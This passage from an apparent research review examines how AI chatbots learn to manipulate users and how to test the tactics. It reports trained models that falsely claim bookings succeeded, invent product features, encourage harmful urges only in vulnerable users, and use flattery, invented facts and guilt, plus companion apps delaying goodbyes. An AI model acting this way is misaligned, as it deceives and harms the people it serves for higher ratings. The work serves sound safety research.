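| Satisfaction after learning the truth (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

On the scale of actual benefit, buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1, so people using the first chatbot would on average have been better off buying nothing. That chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. A company that collected only immediate ratings from customers would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots.

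The human study did not include the chatbot from before training, so it doesn't show how much worse the training made it for people. In simulation, users grew more satisfied but benefited less as training on immediate feedback continued. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar trade-off. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the evaluators' top rating, but in the paper's shopping test, empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true but misleading statements became more common.

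The results may differ because some evaluators could check the outputs more easily than others. Pan and colleagues' annotators could read the whole essay, which contained everything they needed to judge. Wen and colleagues' readers couldn't finish the passage in three minutes, and Liang and colleagues' shoppers couldn't see the products' features. Once the shoppers learned the truth, their ratings of the first chatbot dropped by more than a point. This is only a plausible explanation, because the studies also differed in their tasks, models and training. A direct test would randomly assign evaluators different amounts of time or information to judge the same outputs.

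Checking a reward model against people is expensive, so *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) tested only nine. It trained a separate language model on each one's preferences, then collected human votes on the resulting models through Chatbot Arena. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) proposes a cheaper method that uses repeated human ratings to forecast how much people will gain as training raises a given score. The method covers only small departures from the original model, so it may not predict a failure like version 12, which Nie and colleagues blamed on training too aggressively.

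## How is a learned policy turned into tactics an experiment can vary?

Running a whole policy on people shows whether it influences them, but not which of its tactics are responsible. To measure the effect of a single tactic, researchers have to isolate it from the policy and vary it while keeping the rest of the conversation the same. They can then test a mild version of the tactic even when running the whole policy would be dangerous.

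Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a policy of this dangerous kind. They had a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk to simulated users, and repeatedly retrained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model had already had safety training and behaved well at first in almost every case. It then learned new behaviour in four settings:

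- **Therapy:** Users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage it.
- **Booking:** The booking tool failed out of the user's sight. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice:** Users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them more likely to do it.
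- **Politics:** The model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

In the therapy setting, the team also tried a version in which only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background details and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Williams and colleagues ran no experiments with real users, which they say would have been very costly and possibly unethical. They argue that Wen and colleagues' human results make their own more credible, and that users should be easier to exploit than paid raters because a model has more information about them. Their argument is plausible, but Wen and colleagues measured whether people accepted wrong answers, not whether they would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use.

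### From transcripts to labels

No standard method exists for extracting tactics from a policy, but the methods of several studies fit together into five steps:

1. Sample conversations from the trained policy and from the same model before training.
2. Find out how the two sets differ.
3. Label the tactics and measure how well the labellers agree.
4. Estimate which tactics go with success in simulation.
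5. Write each tactic as an instruction or a fixed script, and check that it appears in the new messages.

The sample has to include the situations in which the policy misbehaves. If only 2% of users are vulnerable, 500 randomly chosen conversations will include about ten of them. Williams and colleagues' trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. It is better to sample extra conversations with vulnerable users and pair each with a nearly identical conversation. Williams and colleagues made such a comparison with two users who differed only in their character traits, and the model replied to them very differently. Asking the model to explain its tactics is less useful, because its written reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user.

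For the second step, *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal, 2025) offers a procedure for comparing any two sets of texts. First, a program learns to guess which set a text came from. If it beats chance on new texts, the sets differ. A language model then reads part of the data and proposes themes that might explain the difference, and people score the remaining texts for those themes without knowing which set each came from. Finally, the researchers check how well the theme scores alone identify the source. Suppose the program guesses correctly 90% of the time and the theme scores 70%, where chance is 50%. The themes then capture about half of the detectable difference, and the policy is probably also doing something they don't describe. The paper demonstrates the procedure on academic abstracts, so its value for chatbot transcripts is untested.

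Labellers often disagree about whether a message uses a given tactic. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to detect eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and false urgency. The model matched experts' labels 95% of the time on clear examples, but on a harder set it matched ordinary people's labels only 57% of the time. On a small sample of the hard cases, agreement between experts and ordinary people was slightly below chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement between experts and the model was only a little better, at 0.15. If labellers can't agree on whether a message contains false urgency, researchers need a narrower definition before they can test its effect.

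Subtle tactics are especially easy to miss. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) told language models to steer simulated users towards decisions against the users' own goals. Models that planned their approach first were subtler, received lower manipulation scores from an automated detector, and succeeded more often. When the model made a single recommendation, simulated users accepted it 14.7% of the time with planning and 2.1% without. When the model could respond to the user's first reaction, the rates were 35.8% and 5.6%.

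Pi and colleagues identified tactics by searching the plans for keywords. They counted words such as "conflict" or "justify" as signs that the model was exploiting cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent beliefs, and found them in 87.5% of plans. These words have many other uses, and a plan does not show what the model went on to write, so researchers should label tactics from the messages that users saw.

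### Why the commonest tactic may not matter most

A policy can learn to use a tactic often even if the tactic contributes little to its success, as Han and colleagues' chatbot probably did with its extra goodbyes. The tactic a policy uses most is therefore not always the best one to test.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared how often tactics were used with their effect on the user's resistance in 13,000 simulated conversations. Thirteen language models each played an assistant with a hidden goal in 1,000 scenarios, and GPT-4o played the user. GPT-4o also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics and rated the user's resistance from 0 (gave in completely) to 1 (stayed independent). The table shows the three most frequent tactics and the three associated with the steepest fall in resistance.

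| Tactic | Average score | Change in resistance per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and excessive empathy | Above 3 | −0.033 |
| Pretending to share the user's goals | Above 3 | −0.010 |
| Pretending to be neutral | Above 3 | +0.026 |
| False claims of authority | Below 1 | −0.126 |
| False concessions and promises | Below 1 | −0.120 |
| Invented facts | Below 1 | −0.108 |

The rare tactics were associated with a much larger loss of resistance. Emotional blackmail, also rare, had the most consistent relationship with resistance (a correlation of −0.81), but its slope was only about half as steep as those of the other rare tactics. Researchers choosing what to test should look at both measures, because correlation measures how reliably two scores move together, while slope measures how much one score changes for a given change in the other.

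These figures are weak evidence of causation. Yue and colleagues calculated them from 65 averages, one for each model in each of five types of scenario. Models that often invent facts may also differ from the others in other ways. The same judge scored both the tactics and the resistance, so a false claim may have made it more likely to rate the user as swayed. The simulated user was also instructed to waver 30 to 60% of the time when the assistant targeted a weakness, so part of the response came from the instructions.

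Success rates can mislead even within one policy's transcripts. A policy may save its strongest pressure for users who are already resisting, which would make pressure look ineffective. *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (2024) lists conditions under which features found in texts can be interpreted causally, including that texts are randomly assigned to readers and that the features do not always occur together. Transcripts from a learned policy fail the first condition because the policy picks its messages to suit the user. Researchers can easily fix this in simulation by running new conversations and randomly assigning whether the assistant uses the tactic.

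Researchers should also estimate a tactic's effect using different conversations from the ones where they found it, because it may have stood out there by luck. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) recommends splitting the data for this purpose and warns that each half then gives less precise results. With simulated users, researchers can generate more conversations.

Testing tactics on other simulators can also weed out some that work only on the simulator they were learned from. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), persuaders trained against one language model also became more persuasive with two others, so they had learned more than the first model's quirks.

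### Writing the tactic and checking it

A fixed script gives every participant the same words, but it can't cover unexpected questions. An instruction to a language model, such as "create a sense of urgency", allows a natural conversation, but the model may not follow the instruction or may add other tactics. Researchers therefore need to confirm that the experiment varied what it was supposed to vary, which psychologists call a manipulation check.

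A study by Akbulut and colleagues shows why the check has to use the conversations with people. They gave one version of a model a hidden goal and an instruction to use manipulative cues, and another version only the goal. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies to people contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8% of the second's. With simulated participants, the figures were 64.5% and 22.3%. A team that checked its instruction only in simulation would have expected about twice as many manipulative replies as people received.

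If the check shows that some participants never saw the tactic, the researchers should still compare everyone by assigned group and report how often the tactic appeared. The model may have used the tactic only with people who argued back, so dropping the others would undo the random assignment. The check should also cover message length and the number of facts, since an urgent message that is also more informative may persuade because of the information rather than the urgency.

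### Choosing a design

The simplest design compares one tactic with a neutral control. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) uses this design on AI agents. Before a task, some agents read a persuasive conversation unrelated to the task, some read a neutral conversation and some read nothing. The neutral group matters because any extra text might change behaviour. This design can clearly show the effect of one tactic, but not how that tactic works alongside others.

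A factorial design tests tactics in combination. With two tactics, some participants get neither, some get one and some get both, which shows whether the two together do more than the sum of their separate effects. The number of groups doubles with each added tactic, so crossing all eight of Akbulut and colleagues' cues would take 256 groups. Researchers usually cross two or three tactics, or run a selected subset of the combinations and assume that the more complicated interactions are small.

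A component design compares an intact policy with versions that lack some of its parts. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added parts instead, comparing a neutral assistant, one with a hidden goal, and one with the same goal and a list of psychological strategies. The list added little to the harm. Removing a part from a learned policy is harder because the policy may learn another tactic in its place. When Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to steer users away from booking. Editing the tactic out of finished messages avoids this problem, provided the edited conversation still makes sense.

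### A worked example

The booking setting is mild enough to adapt for people. In one of Williams and colleagues' examples, the booking tool fails and the assistant asks whether the user really wants to go to New York in such weather. An honest assistant would report the error. The reply therefore contains two tactics, hiding the failure and casting doubt on the trip, and a factorial experiment can separate them:

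| | No doubt about the trip | Doubt about the trip |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports the failure** | "The booking failed. Shall I try again, or would you like another flight?" | "The booking failed. Are you sure you want to travel in this weather?" |
| **Hides the failure** | "Before I continue, would you like a window seat or an aisle seat?" | "Before I continue, are you sure you want to travel in this weather?" |

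Participants would plan an imaginary trip and rate the assistant, and the researchers would record who gave up on the trip. Everyone would see the same weather forecast beforehand, so that the doubtful messages gave no new information. Independent labellers would check the messages. After the ratings, participants would say whether they thought the booking had gone through. The researchers would also show the same four messages to the original simulated users, to calculate an effect ratio for each tactic.

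Suppose 30% of participants give a thumbs up when the assistant reports the failure and raises no doubt. Raising doubt alone increases this to 34%, and hiding the failure alone increases it to 38%. Using both tactics increases it to 60%, a gain of 30 points, although the separate gains add up to only 12. Testing each tactic in its own small experiment would have made the policy look fairly harmless.

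### What extraction loses

Combinations of tactics can also unfold over several messages. Pi and colleagues' planning models often agreed with the user's goal, then stressed its risks, and then introduced an alternative. Each message might have little effect by itself. In *CogManip*, false authority and invented facts appeared mostly in the middle of conversations, and emotional blackmail towards the end. A script that opens with emotional blackmail therefore tests it at a point where the models seldom used it.

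A fixed script also can't adapt to the person. Liu and colleagues point out that people may resist because their belief is entrenched, the message threatens their identity, they dislike being pushed, or they are torn, and that each reason calls for a different strategy. A policy that distinguishes these people could succeed with all of them, but any one of its tactics, used on everyone, helps with some and backfires with others.

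Targeting makes the problem worse. If a tactic raises the chance of a harmful choice by 50 percentage points among 2% of people and does nothing to the rest, the average effect is 1 point. Most experiments would miss it, even though the policy would seriously harm the people it targets. A null result for a tactic therefore does not show that the policy it came from is harmless. The result is more reassuring if the sample included enough of the people the policy targets, a group that talked to the intact policy also showed no effect, and the manipulation check shows that the tactic reached participants.

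## How many participants does a test of a tactic need?

A null result is reassuring only if the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It depends on the size of the effect, the number of participants and how much people's answers vary for reasons other than the tactic.

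The standard deviation (SD) measures that variation. Dividing an effect by the SD gives a standardised effect, which researchers can compare across scales. If a chatbot moves the average answer on a 100-point scale by 5 points and the SD is 25, the standardised effect is 0.2.

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to two equal groups, and only one group meets the tactic. They want 80% power, and they will call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Each group then needs

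n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

people, where σ is the SD and δ is the difference between the group averages. To pass the 5% threshold, the estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). The extra 0.84 gets it past the threshold 80% of the time. Because δ is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

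- A shift of 2 points on a 100-point scale with an SD of 25 takes 2,450 people per group.
- A standardised effect of 0.2 takes 392 per group.
- Telling a success rate of 78% from one of 81% takes about 2,800 per group. For yes-or-no outcomes, 0.78 × 0.22 + 0.81 × 0.19 replaces 2σ².

The last case matches the evacuation study, in which the zero-shot operator convinced 78% of people and DiPS convinced 81%. Zhang and colleagues had 54 human conversations per operator. With 54 separate people in each group, the power to detect that difference would have been about 7%. DiPS would have had to convince about 96% of people for the power to reach 80%.

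Each participant talked to all three operators, however, so the researchers could compare each person's results across operators, which removes some of the variation between people. If people's results with two operators had a correlation of 0.5, the comparison would still need about 1,400 people, each talking to both operators, which is 26 times as many as the study had.

### What raises the number

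Testing many tactics makes false positives more likely. If twenty tactics have no effect and each is tested independently at the 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will be significant. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With eight tactics, detecting a standardised effect of 0.2 then requires about 640 people per group instead of 392.

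Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, compared eight strategies for getting UK adults to sign a real petition. They used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. They planned for 1,000 people per strategy and 2,000 in a control group that discussed something neutral. A large control group is efficient because every strategy is compared with it.

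Comparing tactics with each other takes far more people than comparing them with a neutral control. The eight strategies raised the signing rate by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points. By the formula, detecting the smallest of these effects takes at most 150 people per group. The best two strategies were only 2.5 points apart, and detecting a gap that small could take up to 6,300 people per group. The trial was large enough to show that the strategies were not all equally effective (p = 0.002), but too small to reliably rank strategies with similar effects.

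Detecting interactions between tactics also takes many participants. In the imagined booking experiment, hiding the failure and raising doubt together gained 18 points more than the sum of their separate effects. Detecting an interaction that large takes about 220 people for each of the four messages, or 880 in all. Detecting an interaction of 5 points would take about 11,400 in all.

Dropout and delay add to the number of participants a test needs. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 US voters a chatbot to use in daily life. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. 81% answered the final survey. At that response rate, a study that needs 392 people per group has to recruit 484 per group. Extra recruits don't remove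 the bias that arises if a tactic drives some people out of the study, but in the chatbot experiment the response rate was almost the same in every group.

Effects also fade. In an earlier part of the study, the chatbot presented social media favourably to people who had been asked to discuss it. Their attitudes shifted by 0.168 SD immediately and were still shifted by 0.101 SD three weeks later. The formula gives about 560 people per group to detect the immediate effect and about 1,540 to detect the later one, before allowing for dropout.

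Telling participants what to expect may weaken the effect too. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that warnings reduced AI persuasion by 48% across two experiments with 3,208 people. If a detailed consent form reduced persuasion by as much, the experiment would need nearly four times as many participants.

### What lowers the number

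Measuring people's beliefs beforehand is often the cheapest way to reduce the number of participants a test needs. Much of the variation in final answers comes from what people already believed, and researchers can adjust for it. If earlier and later answers correlate at ρ, the adjustment multiplies the required number of participants by 1 − ρ². In the first example, a correlation of 0.7 reduces the number from 2,450 to about 1,250, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to about 880.

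Velez and colleagues had up to six earlier measures of each person's view of basic income. Adjusting for these measures helped reduce the standard error to 0.018 SD with 2,566 people. Without the adjustment, it would have been roughly twice as large, so they would have needed about four times as many participants to get the same precision.

Asking several questions about the same belief also reduces the number of participants needed, because averaging the answers removes some of the random error. With four questions that have a correlation of 0.6 with one another, the reduction is 30% compared with a single question. Researchers can also show each person different tactics on different topics. They should randomise the order and not count ten answers from one person as ten participants. This design suits role-play better than real beliefs, because someone whose mind has changed can't start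 the next conversation from the same position.

Recruiting only the people a tactic targets can reduce the number of participants needed even further. In the earlier example, a tactic raises the chance of a harmful choice by 50 percentage points among 2% of people and has no effect on the rest. If 20% would make that choice anyway, a trial on the general population needs about 25,500 people per group. Among the targeted 2%, the formula gives about 12 per group, although it is only approximate for groups that small.

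### Why the best tactic in simulation looks better than it is

Researchers who try many tactics on simulated users usually test the highest-scoring one on people. Its score in simulation probably overstates its effect, even if the simulator is perfect, because the highest score tends to reflect luck as well as a good tactic.

Suppose twenty tactics all have a true standardised effect of 0.2, and researchers estimate each one independently with a standard error of 0.1. On average, the highest of the twenty estimates will be 1.87 standard errors too high, so the tactic that ranks first will appear to have an effect of about 0.39. A human trial planned for that effect would have just over 100 people per group instead of the 392 it needs. Its power would be about 30%, so it would probably find no significant effect, which would look like a failure to transfer from simulation to humans.

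The simulator may also exaggerate every effect. If it doubles them, the effect on people is 0.1, so the trial needs about 1,570 people per group, and the power of the small trial falls to about 11%.

Retesting the winning tactic in new simulated conversations removes the part of its measured effect that came from luck, but it doesn't correct for simulated effects being larger than those in people. Instead of relying on the simulated effect, researchers can size the human trial to detect the smallest effect that would matter. For a service with millions of users, that might be a shift of one percentage point.

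### Effects in recent trials

Published experiments on people show which effect sizes are realistic. The table applies the basic formula to some recent results, without any reduction in sample size from using earlier measurements.

| Comparison | Standardised effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| AI conversations against conspiracy beliefs, average of nine trials in a review cited by Velez and colleagues | 0.45 | about 80 |
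| One openly persuasive conversation about basic income, Velez and colleagues | 0.36 | about 120 |
| AI conversation to increase support for a petition, second experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues | 0.15 | about 700 |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion about basic income, Velez and colleagues | 0.034 | about 13,600 |

The two results on basic income come from the same study. The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert chatbot, so detecting the covert effect takes more than a hundred times as many people. Basic income never came up in conversation for 40% of the covert group. Even with its earlier measures, the study had 80% power only for effects of about 0.05 SD or more, and the 95% interval around its covert estimate ran from zero to 0.069.

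The number of participants needed also depends on the outcome measured. In the second experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 points but donations to the organisation behind the petition by only 6.1 points. Detecting the effect on signing takes at most about 100 people per group, while detecting the effect on donations could take about 1,050.

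Comparisons between AI and human persuaders can involve even smaller differences. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants in total and found an average difference of 0.02 SD in favour of AI, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093. Detecting a difference that small would take about 39,000 people per group. But about 76% of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular comparison.

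Their search ended in May 2025 and covered only older models. A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found an advantage for AI. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Researchers who plan a trial around an older model's results may therefore expect too small an effect.

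### What a pilot can establish

A pilot (a small trial run before the main one) with 100 people split into two groups gives a 95% interval that extends about 0.39 either side of the estimated standardised effect. An estimate of 0.2 would be compatible with anything from a small effect in the wrong direction (−0.19) to an effect of 0.59. With 30 people, the interval extends about 0.7 either side. Pilots this small can detect only very large effects, and they can't rank tactics.

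A significant result from a small pilot can also mislead. With 50 people per group, an estimate has to reach about 0.39 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2, any significant estimate in the right direction will be at least about twice the true effect.

Pilots of 30 to 100 people are more useful for checking the experiment itself. They can show whether participants understand the instructions, whether the software works and whether the tactic appears in the messages. They also give a rough estimate of the SD. If 100 people's answers have an SD of 25, the true SD is probably between 22 and 29. If none of 100 participants reports distress, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 10% if none of 30 does.

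Even a large pilot measures the effect only under its own conditions. Before launching their chatbot, Velez and colleagues tested its two language models on 1,000 people recruited online. A single persuasive conversation about basic income shifted attitudes by 0.56 SD with one model and 0.82 SD with the other. Someone who planned the covert trial around the lower figure would have recruited 50 people per group, but detecting an effect of 0.034 SD requires about 13,600 per group.

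Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, show how unreliable a pilot's estimates can be. They divided the data from two completed trials that had encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, treating a fifth of each as a pilot. In the Ghana trial, the pilot suggested that a large cash payment reduced vaccination by 6.9 points, but in the data held back for testing, the payment increased it by 11.2 points. The Ghana pilot had only ten or eleven villages per group, so chance differences between villages obscured the effect. Language models trained on the pilots reproduced these errors, and their predictions of the treatment effects were no more accurate, within sampling error, than predicting no effect.

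### Combining simulated and human answers

Simulated answers can still save some participants if researchers use human answers to correct them. In prediction-powered inference, researchers have background information on a large group of people, question a random sample of them and simulate everyone's answers. The sample shows how far the simulation is off on average, and the researchers correct for that error:

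estimate = λ × (average prediction for people not questioned) + average of (real answer − λ × prediction) for people questioned.

The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the simulation. If the simulation's predictions are useless, λ should be close to 0, which leaves the ordinary average of the human results.

Suppose researchers question 200 of 1,200 people, and 45% say they would accept an offer. The simulation predicts 58% for those 200 people and 60% for the other 1,000. With λ set to 1, the estimated acceptance rate is 60 + (45 − 58), or 47%. To estimate a tactic's effect, the researchers would calculate this rate for the tactic group and the control group, then subtract the control group's rate from the tactic group's.

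The correction removes a constant error, so a simulator that exaggerates everyone's answers by the same amount can still be useful. What matters is the correlation ρ between its predictions and the real answers. If a share *s* of the people have only simulated answers, the method is worth multiplying the number of human participants by

1 / (1 − *s*ρ²).

With *s* at 0.75 and ρ at 0.4, the gain is about 14%. Even unlimited simulated answers would raise it to only 19%.

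Batistoni and colleagues found that this formula predicted the gains in the Swedish trial almost exactly. The best gain was 15%, equivalent to adding about 250 people to a sample of 1,657. A simple regression based on four questions about attitudes to vaccination did about as well, with gains of 9 to 15%. Asking people a few relevant questions beforehand may therefore make the language model unnecessary. The average gain from models trained on the pilot fell from 10% to 2% when the team replaced each predicted probability with a simulated yes or no.

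In Ghana, no gain was distinguishable from zero. Vaccination depended heavily on the village, and participants' background information did not show which villages had high rates. The human answers came from only 45 villages, and spreading the same number of participants across 134 would have reduced the standard error by 31 to 41%, as much as questioning 2.7 times as many people in whole villages would have.

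Predictions may work better when researchers know more about each person. In *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations*, Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues (2026) gave language models summaries of people's past activity and had the models predict ratings of films, jokes, music and books. Combining these predictions with human ratings reduced the required sample by up to 30%. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) concludes that simulations are most reliable when they draw on data from the same survey, and that polling many models cannot replace real people.

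Benomar and colleagues also tried using the simulation only to predict which of two versions would win. They made it easier for a result in the predicted direction to count as significant, and harder for one in the opposite direction. This reduced the number of participants needed when the predictions were accurate, as with films, but could increase it when they were noisy, as with jokes. In a test of an influence tactic, this method would also make it harder to detect that the tactic had backfired.

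Prediction-powered inference can fail if the people questioned are not a random sample, because the simulation's average error for them may differ from its average error for everyone else. Researchers also need human answers for every tactic they test, because a correction measured for one tactic can make the estimate for another worse. In the evacuation study, applying the retrieval operator's correction to DiPS would have lowered DiPS's simulated success rate from 63% to 50%, further from its rate with people. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) considers how to divide a fixed number of human answers among several questions before collecting any.

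## Which conversational tactics have moved people in controlled experiments?

Controlled experiments have tested flattery, guilt, appeals to facts and several other tactics on groups of 233 to almost 77,000 people. Researchers took most of these tactics from the psychology of persuasion or from products already in use, and few from policies trained on simulated users. The results therefore show which tactics people respond to, but only occasionally whether a simulation would have identified them.

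### A hidden goal, with and without a list of tactics

In the smallest of these experiments, Sabour and colleagues gave 233 people three imaginary problems each to solve with an assistant built on GPT-4o. About half the participants chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and the rest dealt with emotional problems, such as criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Of the harmful trackers, one showed signs of an online scam, one was over budget, and one was cheap to buy but needed a subscription that eventually cost more. Participants rated the four options from 1 to 10, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

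The team randomly assigned each person to one of three assistants. They instructed the neutral assistant to help the user. The manipulative assistant had a hidden goal of steering the user to a harmful option. It earned 100 points for a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. The team also instructed it to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities. The third assistant had the same goal and instructions, plus a list of 11 psychological tactics with examples.

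| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful moves in purchases (35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the hidden goal), but only the table's figures add up to 100% with the other outcomes. The paper also counted a switch from one harmful option to another as a harmful move, so not everyone who made one ended up worse off. The drop in moves to the good option is clearer evidence of harm.

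The list of tactics made no measurable difference to people's decisions. For purchases, the 95% interval for its effect on harmful moves is about −14 to +11 percentage points, but this treats every decision as independent. Each person made three decisions, so the true uncertainty is greater. With the list, people rated the good product lower (5.15 against 5.81), but in the emotional problems they also rated the harmful option the assistant was promoting lower (6.61 against 7.19). Neither difference in ratings was significant after correction for multiple tests.

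It would be wrong to conclude that tactics don't matter. GPT-4o presumably knew these tactics already, and the assistant without the list could have used them anyway. Sabour and colleagues counted tactics only for the assistant that had the list:

| Tactic | Share of replies, purchases | Share of replies, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Associating the harmful option with pleasure | 29.8% | 45.8% |
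| Diverting attention from drawbacks | 23.1% | 14.4% |
| Presenting drawbacks as benefits | 15.8% | 8.8% |
| Flattery and charm | 13.7% | 15.3% |
| Inventing information | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| Feigning innocence | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Making users doubt their own judgement | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Urgency | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Guilt | 2.4% | 5.1% |
| Dismissing concerns | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Claiming superior knowledge | 0.1% | 0.3% |
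| Other | 1.4% | 2.9% |

The assistant mostly used pleasant tactics and rarely invented facts or claimed authority, much like the assistants in the simulated conversations that Yue and colleagues scored. The experiment doesn't show how well any one tactic worked, because it didn't vary the tactics separately.

The list may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the purchase problems, 28.9% of people whose assistant had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only the hidden goal and none of those with the neutral assistant. The difference between the two manipulative assistants could be due to chance. Most people who talked to either one still called it helpful.

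### Arguing with facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared persuasion tactics in a trial with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The trial came before the petition experiments and was much larger. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which a model argued for it. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. One told it only to be as persuasive as possible, and the other seven described particular strategies.

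The most effective instruction was to present facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. The next best strategy beat the simple instruction by 1.4 points. Two well-known techniques did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which means asking about people's experiences and listening without judgement. Three methods of tailoring the conversation to the individual added only 0.4 points on average.

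When instructed to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. However, the team didn't vary the number of claims on its own, so the difference may partly reflect other qualities of fact-filled messages, such as sounding more confident or more serious.

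The team also tried two ways of training models to persuade. Fine-tuning open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added 0.3 points, which could be chance. The other method used a reward model fitted to 56,283 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would move a person. The persuader drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points for open models. It raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

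The reward model's predictions carried over to new people, at least in direction. Choosing among a dozen drafts keeps the reply close to what the persuader might have written anyway. This leaves less room to exploit the reward model's errors than the aggressive training that Nie and colleagues blamed for Meta's failed version 12. The method helped commercial models less, making no difference in one experiment (−0.1 points) and adding 0.8 points in another. The team suggests that these models' drafts were more alike, so the reward model had less to choose between.

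### What happened to accuracy

Another language model, which could search the web, checked the persuaders' claims and rated 81% of them as accurate. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The tactics and training that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

- With the instruction to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.
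- Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims from open models by 2.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised it by 4.9 points but barely affected persuasion.
- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

The false claims may have been a by-product of making more claims. After accounting for the total number of claims, the team found no evidence that inaccurate claims added to persuasion. Telling a Llama model to make up information also did not significantly change its persuasiveness, but this was a weak test because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

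Hackenburg and colleagues expected that AI could surpass even elite human persuaders because it can produce information quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* later compared AI with random online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts.

### Delaying a goodbye

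Companies that offer chatbots as friends or partners often earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent a scripted farewell, and the team collected 200 responses from each app. The abstract refers to 1,200 "real farewells", although a program sent them.

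Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation 37% of the time on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. Two authors sorted the manipulative responses into six tactics.

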